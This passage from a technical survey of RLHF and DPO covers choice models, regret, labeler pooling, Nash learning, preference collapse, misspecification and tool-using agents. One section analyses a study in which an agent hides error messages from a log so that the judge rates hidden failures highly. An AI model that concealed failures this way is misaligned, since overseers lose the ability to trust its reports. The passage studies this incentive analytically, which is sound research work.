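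Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect further training, but changing the size of the gaps between scores does. The recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic sentences by about 10 points on average for the small model and 26 for the larger one, so the same β would restrain the two policies to very different degrees. In the reported runs, retraining with the recovered reward worked about as well as training with the true reward. The small model's share of toxic outputs was 5.6% before RLHF, 4.2% after RLHF with the true reward, and 4.1% after RLHF with the recovered reward. For the larger model, the figures were 6.8%, 6.1% and 6.1%.

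*Learning from Failures* (2025) criticises methods of this kind for treating all preference pairs equally, and reports that concentrating on failures reduces the ambiguity. This can help choose among rewards that fit a limited set of pairs. It can't remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping, because rewards that differ only by shaping fit every pair of complete responses equally well, including the difficult ones.

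## Whether people choose as the model assumes

All the results so far assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice. As RLHF uses it, the model assumes that people judge a response by its total reward, that one reward fits all the labelers, and that labelers can see everything the reward depends on. Training then usually turns a modest majority among labelers into a much larger one in the optimal policy.

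### Reward or regret

Suppose a delivery van pays $1 for every move. In one clip it makes two moves towards its destination, and in another it makes two moves away from it. Both clips cost $2, so someone who judges by summed reward has no preference between them. Most people would presumably prefer the clip where the van gets closer.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a case like this to argue that people judge by regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. For two clips τ₁ and τ₀, the rival formulas are

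- summed reward: P(τ₁ ≻ τ₀) = σ(Σ_τ₁ r − Σ_τ₀ r)
- regret: P(τ₁ ≻ τ₀) = σ(regret(τ₀) − regret(τ₁)), where regret(τ) = Σ_t (V(s_t) − Q(s_t,a_t))

V and Q are the ordinary values of the best behaviour, with no KL penalty, so each term is minus the advantage of an action. When every action has a certain result, the values of the states in between cancel:

regret(τ) = V(first state) − (Σ_τ r + V(last state))

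Driving towards the destination has a regret of zero, while driving away from it has a regret of $4, the cost of two wasted moves and two more to get back.

To test which formula fits people better, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned $50 at its destination and lost $50 if it hit a sheep, and each move cost a dollar or two depending on the road surface. They taught the rules to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each worker 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After dropping people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

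| Choice model | Average loss on held-out preferences | exp(−loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column is the typical probability that a model gave to the answer people chose. Regret did better, but neither formula predicted individual answers well. There is more direct evidence in pairs with the same difference in summed reward, where people still favoured the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Learning with the regret formula also led to a near-optimal policy more often when there were about 18 to 90 preferences, although both formulas always did so with 180 or more.

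This is good evidence that people look beyond the reward inside a clip, at least in a game they have practised and whose rewards they have learned. It is weaker evidence that they compute regret, because that requires them to recognise the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues concede that this is less plausible when people have less expertise.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret and the developer fits a summed reward anyway, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, found this less harmful than it sounds. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so an agent can take the action that scores highest. The advantage is also the true reward shaped with the value function as the potential, so treating it as a reward leaves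 the optimal policies unchanged.

Errors in the fit do more damage. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't identify a constant added to the reward of every step, which can determine whether finishing a task is worthwhile. An agent will never stop if it can repeat a loop with a positive total reward, and will always try to finish if every loop loses reward. Knox and colleagues compared agents that maximised the learned advantage as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the bias towards looping or finishing predicted which agent did better in 73 of them.

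Text forms a tree with no loops, and comparing complete answers of different lengths would reveal a constant added to the reward for every token. But a constant added for every turn of a conversation would cancel when labelers compare single replies, since each reply is one turn. A developer who summed such a reward over many turns could train a model to prolong conversations or cut them short, even if no labeler preferred either.

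### Why complete answers fit both accounts

The two formulas make the same prediction for complete answers to the same prompt, so comparing such answers can't show which formula labelers follow. Both answers start from the same state and end where the remaining value is zero, so the regret of each is V(x) − r(x,y), and V(x) cancels. The same holds for soft values. The sum of the soft advantages is the sum of scaled log-ratios in the DPO loss, so one can derive DPO by assuming that labelers judge by either reward or regret.

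A reply in a conversation is different, because it is only part of the exchange. Developers usually fit a reward to single replies and then train the model to maximise it one reply at a time, ignoring each reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that maximising one step at a time is an odd way to use a reward but is correct for an advantage. For instance, a clarifying question achieves little by itself, and a labeler who prefers it is presumably thinking about the answer it makes possible. This makes the regret account more coherent for chat models, though Knox and colleagues did not test the argument on labelers who judge chat.

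Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turned regret into a training method. Without discounting and in the KL convention, their loss for a preferred clip τ_w and a rejected clip τ_l is

−log σ(β Σ_τw log(π_θ/π_ref) − β Σ_τl log(π_θ/π_ref))

The clips can start and end anywhere. Inverse preference learning, which assumes summed reward, has to keep estimating the soft values at both ends of each clip. Here those values are already part of what people are assumed to judge. DPO is the special case in which each clip is a single action and both clips start from the same state.

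On simulated robot tasks with image inputs, the method trained 1.6 times as fast as one that first learned a reward, with less than a quarter of the parameters. The labels in those tests came from an algorithm that estimated regret, so the results are not evidence of how people choose. On benchmarks with human labels, the method scored higher than the best rival on one dataset (109.1 against 88.6) and lower on another (48.3 against 76.6). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the one person who labelled the second dataset followed preset rules instead of judging regret.

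Someone who judges an unfinished clip by its prospects must assume something about what happens next. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object that the optimal advantage assumes perfect behaviour from then on. They define regret by the policy that produced the clip, which replaces Q*(s,a) with Q^π(s,a), the value of the action if that policy continues. The two values differ by β times the expected total KL divergence of the policy from the optimal one over all later steps.

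The four-response example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a labeler compares the unfinished answers A and B.

| What the labeler judges | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|
| Reward so far | 50% |
| Prospects if the optimal policy finishes | 62.5% |
| Prospects if the reference policy finishes | 51.5% |

The DPO formula predicts 62.5% for these fragments. That is correct if labelers expect the best continuation, but wrong if they judge by the reward so far. Anyone who collects preferences over partial answers should therefore tell labelers what to assume about the rest of the answer.

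### Pooling different judges

InstructGPT's developers fitted one reward to the choices of about 40 people. Pooled choices generally don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, even if each person's choices follow it exactly.

Suppose half the labelers assign exp(r) of 100, 10 and 1 to the responses X, Y and Z, while the other half are indifferent and toss a coin.

| Comparison | Discerning half | Indifferent half | Pooled | Pooled odds |
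|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 90.9% | 50% | 70.5% | 2.38 |
| Y over Z | 90.9% | 50% | 70.5% | 2.38 |
| X over Z | 99.0% | 50% | 74.5% | 2.92 |

No single reward fits all three rows. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of X over Z must equal the product of the other two odds, 2.38 × 2.38 ≈ 5.69. The pooled odds of X over Z are only 2.92, because the indifferent half keeps any majority from exceeding 75%.

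The fitted reward is then a compromise that depends on which pairs the developer shows labelers. The best fit puts the odds of X over Z at 3.76 if all three pairs are equally common, and at 5.69 if labelers only compare X with Y and Y with Z. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out more generally in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model depends on the policy that generated the responses in its training data. When Bradley–Terry holds exactly, choosing different pairs changes only the precision of the estimate.

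This mixture preserves the ranking of the responses, but pooling labelers can destroy the ranking too. Suppose a third of the labelers rank the responses X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. The majority preferences form a cycle even though every labeler is consistent. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair would give all three responses the same reward, just as it would if every labeler were indifferent.

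It is less clear how often this happens in real preference data. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence of circular preferences in human decisions and notes that Bradley–Terry reward models predict only about 70% of choices correctly. But InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so 70% may be close to the best any model could do.

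### Replacing the reward with a game

Munos and colleagues drop the reward. They train a preference model that takes in two responses and estimates the probability that a random person prefers one to the other, which can represent circular preferences. Training then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result against any rival:

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, in which a policy wins when its response is preferred to the other's. For the circular preferences above, the equilibrium policy produces X, Y and Z each a third of the time.

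To show the benefit, Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people whose pooled preferences also form a cycle. A slight change in the groups' sizes changes which response has the highest fitted reward. A policy that maximises reward then switches entirely from one response to another, while the equilibrium shifts only slightly. The comparison overstates the contrast with RLHF in practice because it leaves out the KL penalty. If the groups make up 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8% of people, the fitted rewards differ by at most about 0.06. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the optimal RLHF policy gives the top response only 44% of the time.

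Munos and colleagues also add a KL penalty to the game and prove that the equilibrium is then unique. At that equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to itself, so the closed form for a fixed reward applies:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(P(y ≻ π*|x)/β)

In Nash learning, the scaled log-ratio is still a reward plus a constant, but the reward is the response's win rate against the policy itself, so it changes whenever the policy does. Nash learning therefore has no fixed reward that explains people's choices and remains meaningful apart from the trained policy, which is the central idea of IRL.

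A preference model also has practical drawbacks. It can't score a response on its own, and comparing every pair among K responses takes K(K − 1)/2 judgements, which may not produce a ranking. The method doesn't necessarily protect minorities either. In the mixture of discerning and indifferent labelers, X beats both rivals, so without a penalty the equilibrium policy always answers X. It would do the same if X won each comparison by only 51% to 49%.

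The experiments don't show how much of any benefit comes from handling circular preferences. With PaLM 2 as the judge, summaries from the best Nash-trained model beat those from an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time, but Munos and colleagues caution that the methods relied on different learned models and present the test as an illustration. Ye and colleagues trained a reward model and a preference model from the same Llama 3 8B checkpoint on the same data. The preference model was more accurate on reasoning (94.8% against 87.8%) and about equal elsewhere. Ranking answers by correctness doesn't produce circular preferences, so the gain on reasoning more likely comes from taking both answers as input together.

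### Preference collapse

Even if the reward describes everyone's preferences perfectly, someone has to decide what the policy should do when people disagree. If 60% of labelers prefer one of two answers, and the reference policy gives both equally often, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives the popular answer 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that answer 98% of the time, because the smaller β raises the odds of 1.5 to the tenth power.

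The optimal policy also depends on the reference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, stress that the odds under the optimal policy are the odds under the reference times the odds from the reward. If the reference gives the popular answer only 10% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives it 14% of the time. They use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the reference almost never gives one of the answers, and the preferences of people who favor that answer have almost no effect on the trained policy.

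Their remedy is a policy that matches the choice distribution, with π(y|x) proportional to exp(r(x,y)). To find a regulariser R that has this policy as its optimum, they maximise Σ_y π(y)(r(y) + R(π(y))). Setting the derivative to zero gives

r(y) + R(π) + πR′(π) = constant

Matching requires r(y) = log π(y) + constant. After substitution, the condition becomes

R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant

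The left side is the derivative of πR(π), so integrating gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The last two terms add only a constant to the objective, so the regulariser is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1.

The resulting policy is the demonstrator assumed in maximum-entropy IRL. It produces each response as often as the labelers would choose it if they applied their rule for choosing between pairs to all possible responses. In the four-response example, it matches the RLHF optimum at β = 1 because the reference policy is uniform.

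For real language models, an entropy bonus alone works badly because a model can earn it by writing nonsense. Training the language model OPT-1.3B with the matching regulariser raised its perplexity (how improbable its text is, token by token) to 2,344, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the entropy bonus only for responses that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and a KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the average divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT, and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B.

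Their evidence that collapse happens in practice is less convincing. They sampled pairs of responses and found that the reference model usually gave one a far higher probability than the other. They suspect this is due to differences in length, since longer texts have lower probabilities. But the probability of one exact text is a poor measure of how often a view appears in a model's responses. Suppose a model produces one short sentence stating an opinion with probability 0.1, and 1,000 longer texts stating the opposite opinion with probability 0.0005 each. The short sentence is 200 times as likely as any one of the longer texts, but the opposite opinion appears five times as often.

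Matching is also the wrong goal when labelers disagree because some of them are mistaken. If 60% of them choose the correct date of a battle and 40% choose a wrong one, a matching policy gives the wrong date 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion. We can't identify those prompts from the comparisons alone, since a 60–40 split looks the same whether it comes from different values or from errors.

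### What the judge cannot see

A labeler can reward only what they see in the response or in the record of how a model produced it. An appendix to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes a case where an agent installs software and the labeler reads a log. The agent can redirect error messages away from the log, so when the log is empty, the labeler has to guess whether an error occurred. The paper's model of how the labeler chooses therefore includes a belief function, which gives the probability the labeler assigns to each sequence of events that could have produced what they saw.

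Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, a failed one is worth −1, and the judge thinks 10% of installations with an empty log have failed. To the judge, a failure with a visible error message has an expected reward of −1, and the same failure with the message hidden has an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the judge compares these two failures by expected reward, they pick the hidden one 86% of the time, although both are equally bad, and collecting more comparisons only makes the developer more certain of the wrong reward.

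Honest agents also face a distorted incentive. A success scores 0.8 with an empty log and 1 with a log that proves it, so training favours a long record even if the user would rather not read it.

The developer can try to correct for this by modelling what the judge believes, but that adds unknowns to the inference. A score of 0.8 for an empty log is equally consistent with a judge who thinks hidden failures happen 10% of the time and are worth −1 and one who thinks they happen 5% of the time and are worth −3. Showing judges more, such as the full error output, avoids this problem but takes more of their time.

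### When the choice model is slightly wrong

No formula describes people's choices exactly, so it matters how much errors in the formula affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward if an adversary chooses the biases. They also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.

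A simple kind of mistake shows how both can be true. Suppose labelers follow Bradley–Terry except that they answer 2% of questions at random, and the developer doesn't know this. The model's choice probabilities are then off by at most one percentage point.

| True odds | True reward gap | Inferred reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 4 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 6.91 | 4.50 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 13.82 | 4.59 |

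Moderate reward gaps are inferred almost correctly, but no inferred gap can exceed log 99 ≈ 4.60, so the error grows without limit as the true gap grows. A dangerous mistake is then rated about as bad as an obvious one. If the reward model adds up the merits of a response, five small merits worth 1 each would outweigh the dangerous mistake.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a learner inferring a reward from an observed policy tolerates no misspecification if it assumes perfectly optimal behaviour. It tolerates much more if it assumes Boltzmann choice between actions, and an intermediate amount if it assumes maximum causal entropy, the soft-Q model of behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) characterises exactly which forms of misspecification each model tolerates. For example, a learner that assumes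 Boltzmann choice can have the wrong temperature and still infer a reward that ranks policies correctly by their return.

That tolerance carries over only partly to RLHF. A wrong value for α, the labelers' consistency, also preserves the ranking, but it rescales the reward and so changes the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

Errors about the environment can be worse. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that, for a very wide range of behavioural models, even a tiny error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of the next state can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For the discount factor, the reason is potential shaping. A learner that assumes a discount factor of γ̂ can add γ̂Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward without affecting the fit. If the true factor is γ, this leaves an error of (γ̂ − γ)Φ(s′), and the data don't limit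 the size of Φ. If Φ is 1,000, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor becomes an error of 10 in the reward. A learner that prefers small rewards would often avoid these worst cases, and they don't arise for comparisons of complete texts, where there is no discounting and the next state is certain.

Experiments suggest that wrong assumptions about how people choose can do more harm than people's irrationality. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner that knew which bias a person had could infer the reward fairly well, and some biases helped by making behaviour more informative. Assuming Boltzmann choice whatever the person's bias reduced accuracy far more than the differences between biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away, and the learner infers that they value the two about equally.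 A reward model trained on the choices of a labeler who reads only the opening of each response would go wrong in much the same way.

Cho and colleagues more recently tested a faulty assumption about the source of the data. Contrastive preference learning treats every clip as if the optimal policy had produced it. When they instead treated each clip as coming from the policy that actually produced it, success rates rose in 22 of 24 combinations of robot task and dataset. The largest gain, from 18% to 84%, was on a bin-picking task with clips from two policies of different skill. The labels came from estimated regret, which suits their method, so the gains may not be as large with human judges.

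## Tools, users and other sources of chance

The soft Bellman equations and the token-level derivation of DPO assume that the next state is the text so far plus the token the model chose. That assumption fails whenever text also comes from another source, such as a user's answer, a web page or a program's error message, because the same words from the model can then lead to different states.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a process for models that solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. In each round, the model reasons and writes a program, the interpreter returns its output, and the next state is the whole history including that output. The states still form a tree, but the model no longer chooses every branch. Chance enters only when the model stops and waits for a reply, so nothing changes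 within the model's turn.

### Averaging over what happens next

When the next state is random, an action is worth its reward plus the average soft value of the states it could lead to:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V*(s')]

The formulas for V* and π* stay the same, and so does the method of working backwards from the end. The new average, taken over the environment's responses, is an ordinary one rather than a log-sum-exp, because the policy can change the probabilities of its own actions, subject to a KL penalty, but not those of the environment's responses.

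For example, let β = 1, and let the reference policy choose evenly between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action has exp(r) = 4. After the risky action, exp(r) is 9 or 1 with equal probability. The average reward of the risky action is (log 9 + log 1)/2 = log 3 ≈ 1.099, compared with log 4 ≈ 1.386 for the safe one. The soft-Q policy therefore picks the risky action with probability 3/(3 + 4) = 3/7, or about 43%.

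Extending the whole-response formula to this case gives a different answer. The formula weights each complete trajectory by exp(return) times its probability under the reference, which here includes the probability of the coin's outcome. The weights are 1/4 × 9 for a risky win, 1/4 × 1 for a risky loss and 1/2 × 4 for the safe action, so the risky action gets 2.5 out of 4.5, a probability of 5/9, or about 56%. The answers differ because this formula averages the exponentials of the risky action's two possible rewards, which gives 5, while the soft-Q calculation takes the exponential of their average, which gives 3.

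A policy that follows the second calculation scores 1.220 on the training objective, below both the untrained reference (1.242) and the optimum (log 3.5 ≈ 1.253). A smaller β widens the gap. At β = 0.1, a policy that weights trajectories by exp(return/β) picks the risky action 99.9% of the time, while the soft-Q policy picks it 5% of the time.

### Optimism and causal entropy

Levine explains the error through the probabilistic reading of control, in which an inspector approves each step with a probability that depends on its reward. Among the approved runs that began with the risky action, the coin landed favorably nine times in ten. Conditioning on approval therefore shifts the apparent odds of both the action and the coin. The resulting policy would suit an agent that had some control over its environment but was penalized for departing from the true probabilities.

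If the agent could turn a fair coin into a 90–10 coin for a KL penalty of 0.368, the risky action would be worth 0.9 × 2.197 − 0.368 = 1.609, or log 5. This equals the soft value after an initial A in the four-response example, where the policy does choose between continuations with exponentiated rewards of 9 and 1. The optimistic calculation treats the coin flip as another token the model can choose. Levine warns that it can favour extremely risky actions as long as they have some chance of a high reward.

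Ziebart and colleagues used this weighting for random transitions in their 2008 paper on taxi routes, as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. Their road map had no random transitions, so the taxi results don't depend on it. Two years later came a replacement. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, start from the fact that an agent doesn't know how chance will turn out until after it has acted. They maximise the causal entropy,

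Σ_t H(A_t | S_1,…,S_t, A_1,…,A_{t−1})

which measures the uncertainty in each action given only the states and actions up to that point. Ordinary conditional entropy conditions on the later states too, as if the gambler could see the coin before betting. With feature matching as the constraint, the solution satisfies

log Z(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) log Z(s')

log Z(s) = log Σ_a Z(s,a)

These are the soft Bellman equations in the entropy convention, with log Z in place of Q and V. The 2008 algorithm averages Z over next states, while the 2010 version averages log Z, which changes 5/9 to 3/7. Levine derives the same equations by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and optimising only the policy.

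Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove that their distribution has the smallest worst-case prediction loss for someone who must predict each action from past information alone. In their helicopter experiment, their method learned a cost function from five noisy simulated attempts at hovering. The best controller for that cost function did at least as well as the attempts, while a maximum-margin method did poorly. This result is less informative about causality, because the maximum-margin method fails on imperfect demonstrations anyway and the test didn't include the 2008 weighting.

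### The term that does not cancel

For the optimal policy, the scaled log-ratio of an action is still its advantage, which is now r(s,a) + E[V*(s')] − V*(s). Adding this up along a trajectory gives

Σ β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = Σ r(s,a) − V*(s_1) + Σ (E[V*(s')] − V*(s_next))

where s_next is the state that actually followed. When the next state is certain, the last sum is zero and the DPO derivation goes through. Otherwise each user reply or tool result leaves a term behind, negative after good luck and positive after bad luck.

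For example, if the gamble's payoff arrives just after the coin lands, a win leads to a state with a soft value of log 9, and a loss leads to one with a soft value of 0.

| Trajectory | Return | −V*(start) | Leftover | Summed log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.386 | −1.253 | 0 | 0.134 |
| Risky, win | 2.197 | −1.253 | −1.099 | −0.154 |
| Risky, loss | 0 | −1.253 | 1.099 | −0.154 |

The two risky runs have the same log-ratio because they contain the same decision. Labelers who judge by return prefer the win 90% of the time, but the DPO formula predicts an even split whatever the policy. V*(start) cancels between two runs from the same prompt, but the leftover terms generally don't because they depend on separate chance events.

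More data does not remove the leftover, even though it averages zero over the environment's outcomes, because DPO fits the probability of each choice, and that probability is not linear in the return. Suppose labelers compare safe runs with risky ones, and wins and losses are equally common. They prefer the risky run 9 times in 13 after a win and once in 5 after a loss, or 44.6% of the time overall. With unlimited data, DPO gives the risky action exactly that overall probability, which happens to be close to the correct 42.9%.

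Rare but large losses do more damage. In a second gamble, the safe action earns 0, while the risky one earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, for an average of −1.1.

| Rule | Risky action, first gamble | Risky action, second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-Q optimum | 42.9% | 25.0% |
| DPO on the model's own actions | 44.6% | 65.8% |
| Trajectories weighted by exp(return) | 55.6% | 71.0% |

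In the second gamble, DPO favours the worse action. However bad a disaster is, it makes the risky action lose only one comparison, so nine modest wins outweigh it. For the same reason, DPO would favour an agent that usually saves a minute by skipping a backup.

All this assumes that labelers judge by outcome. If they judge by regret, they assess the decisions instead, and a run's total advantage exactly equals its summed log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues accordingly describe contrastive preference learning, which assumes that people judge by regret, as suitable for general decision processes. Showing people a win and a loss from the same gamble would test which account fits, because someone who judges by regret would have no preference between them. Comparisons of complete answers written without tools can't test this. A program that checks the final answer always scores by outcome.

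### Theory for predictable environments

Much of the theory of DPO as a soft-Q method excludes random transitions. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) add an exploration bonus to the DPO loss and prove that the resulting method finds a near-optimal policy with a reasonable number of comparisons. Their theorems allow a random prompt but require deterministic transitions after it, and they believe the DPO objective is unsuitable for random dynamics without further changes. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) rely on the same identity between log-ratios and returns in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, which combines existing comparisons with new ones collected during training. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the extension of DPO to general decision processes "not straightforward" and uses deterministic transitions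 in its derivation.

The proof of Xie and colleagues shows that, with deterministic transitions, the summed log-ratio of the policy implied by any soft Q-value estimate equals the trajectory's return, minus the estimated value of the prompt, plus the estimate's Bellman errors, the amounts by which it violates the soft Bellman equation. Fitting comparisons therefore reduces these errors. With random transitions, the sum also includes the leftover, and errors in the estimate can't be separated from luck using a single trajectory. Squaring the sum doesn't separate them either. In the first gamble, a perfect Q-value for the risky action differs from each individual outcome by 1.099, so its squared error is 1.207 even though its Bellman error is zero. The usual correction needs two independent next states from the same action.

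Rafailov and colleagues suggest applying DPO to conversations and to agents that browse the web, and say that training on full trajectories could teach optimal exploration. Their derivation supports this only if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. A frozen copy of the web would qualify because its dynamics are fixed, even if the model hasn't learned them.

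Even then, facts that the model can't predict act much like chance. Suppose the result of the coin flip in the first gamble is fixed in advance for each prompt. The optimal policy would pick the risky action 69% of the time on winning prompts and 20% on losing ones. A model that can't tell these prompts apart has to use one probability for both, and DPO again sets it to 44.6%.

### Masking the environment's tokens

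Xiong and colleagues derive a multi-turn version of DPO whose main change is to mask text that the model didn't write, so that the loss adds up log-ratios only over the model's own tokens. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) also appends the environment's feedback to the state, but it defines the environment as a function that returns a single next state, which rules out chance.

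Masking follows from the objective, because the environment's probabilities are the same under the trained policy and the reference and cancel from their ratio. Without masking, DPO treats the tool's output as part of the model's response. In the gamble, if the reference model predicts the coin correctly and labelers compare every pair of runs, the best fit without masking is the trajectory-weighted policy, which picks the risky action 5/9 of the time and predicts a win nine times in ten. Masking prevents the model from learning this false expectation, but it doesn't remove the leftover, which comes from how labelers respond to luck.

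Xiong and colleagues trained several models on problems derived from the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks. They repeatedly sampled new solutions from the current model and decided which solution was better only by whether the final answer was correct.

| Model | Benchmark | After SFT | After multi-turn preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | GSM8K | 77.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | MATH | 46.1% | 51.2% |
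| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 84.1% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MATH | 51.0% | 54.5% |

These gains show that preference training can improve a tool-using model, but mathematics is an easy case for the theory. A code interpreter nearly always gives the same output for the same program, so the leftover is close to zero. The reward is also only 0 or 1, so no rare outcome can be much worse than an ordinary failure, and all three rules in the comparison of gambles favour whichever single action is more likely to succeed. Tasks that involve a live website or a customer who may lose patience would be a harder test.

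### Comparing from a shared state

The simplest way to keep chance out of a comparison is to compare only final replies to the same conversation. Nothing random happens after them, so ordinary DPO applies. But training then doesn't reward the model for an early question that improves a later answer. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, add that the earlier turns usually come from another model or an older version, so the trained model's own conversations will differ and it may handle them badly.

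Their method, REFUEL, also starts both branches from one state, but continues to the end of the conversation.

1. The current model talks with a user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two different replies at that turn.
3. Each branch continues separately to the end, with the current model writing every later reply.
4. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
5. Training adjusts the policy so that the difference between the two replies' log-ratios, divided by a step size η, matches the difference between the scores.

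The log-ratios here compare the new policy with the current one and cover only the two replies in step 2. Both branches share any luck before that turn. Luck after it makes the scores noisy, but their difference is right on average, and step 5 fits that average because it minimises squared error. In the first gamble, the score difference between risky and safe is 0.811 after a win and −1.386 after a loss. The average is −0.288, or log(3/4), so with η = 1, one round starting from the reference gives the risky action a probability of 3/7, which is the soft-Q answer. In the second gamble, it gives 25%.

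Further rounds move away from that answer, because each one penalises departure from the previous policy instead of the original reference. After two rounds of the first gamble, the odds of the risky action are 9 to 16, and they fall towards zero with more rounds. REFUEL is therefore closer to ordinary reward maximisation in small steps than to a solution of the RLHF objective with a fixed β.

Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can nearly match any policy whose behaviour the training data cover, provided the regression is accurate on average. The guarantee allows random user replies, though the possible shortfall grows with the number of turns. In their experiments, Llama 3.1 70B simulated the user and GPT-4 judged the results. REFUEL did better than DPO and another single-turn method, especially in later turns, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with it beat Llama 3.1 70B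 in long conversations. This is good evidence that training on whole conversations helps with this simulated user, but people may reply in ways that a language model doesn't imitate well.

The main alternative is a learned value function. A second network, the critic, predicts the average future reward from each state, so a lucky outcome counts only by the amount it exceeds the prediction. Gao and colleagues cite two 2024 methods that do this for conversations. They object that a critic with billions of parameters takes a lot of memory and makes training less stable, so REFUEL instead estimates differences from pairs of branches.

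REFUEL has a different requirement, the ability to return to an earlier state and try again. In a simulated conversation, the developer only has to feed the models the same text again. This doesn't work with a real customer, who remembers the first attempt. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't go back either, unless the developer has built a copy of the environment for it to practise in.

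## Limited data, limited models and two training routes

The two-stage route of RLHF and the one-step route of DPO lead to the same policy in theory, but often not in practice. DPO performed better in its original experiments, but Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industry and open-source comparisons in which the two-stage route did better.

### When the two routes agree

Swamy and colleagues prove that the routes agree under three conditions.

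- The classes match. Every reward that the reward model can represent is the implicit reward of some policy that the language model can represent, and the reverse.
- The policy class is rich enough to contain the policy that fits the comparisons best among all possible policies.
- Both optimisations are exact.

If the policy class consists of exactly the optimal policies for the rewards in the reward class, RLHF and DPO search the same set of candidates. Representing each reward by its optimal policy doesn't change which candidate fits the comparisons best, so the second stage of RLHF only converts the best-fitting reward into the policy that DPO would have found directly.

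The theorem doesn't require a lot of data, or data that covers every response. With only ten comparisons, the two routes still agree, though probably on a bad policy. But when coverage is poor, many policies fit the data equally well, and the two routes may reach different ones.

A reward model can't contain more information about labelers than the comparisons it was trained on, and text sampled from the language model adds no human judgements. Any advantage RLHF has over training directly on the comparisons must therefore come from how limited models and imperfect training use the same information.

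### Unanimous comparisons and IPO

Suppose one response beats another in every recorded comparison, and let h be the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. The DPO loss, −log σ(βh), keeps falling as h grows, so the best fit gives the loser a probability of zero. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this happens for every value of β. With a larger β, a smaller h gives the same predicted win rate (99% needs h = 46 at β = 0.1 and h = 4.6 at β = 1), but no β gives a finite optimum, so the KL penalty that β is supposed to control has no effect on where training ends.

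The recorded labels for a pair can easily be unanimous by chance, even when labelers disagree. If labelers prefer a response 80% of the time, three recorded comparisons will all favour it with probability 0.8³, or 51%. In a dataset with one label per pair, every pair is unanimous.

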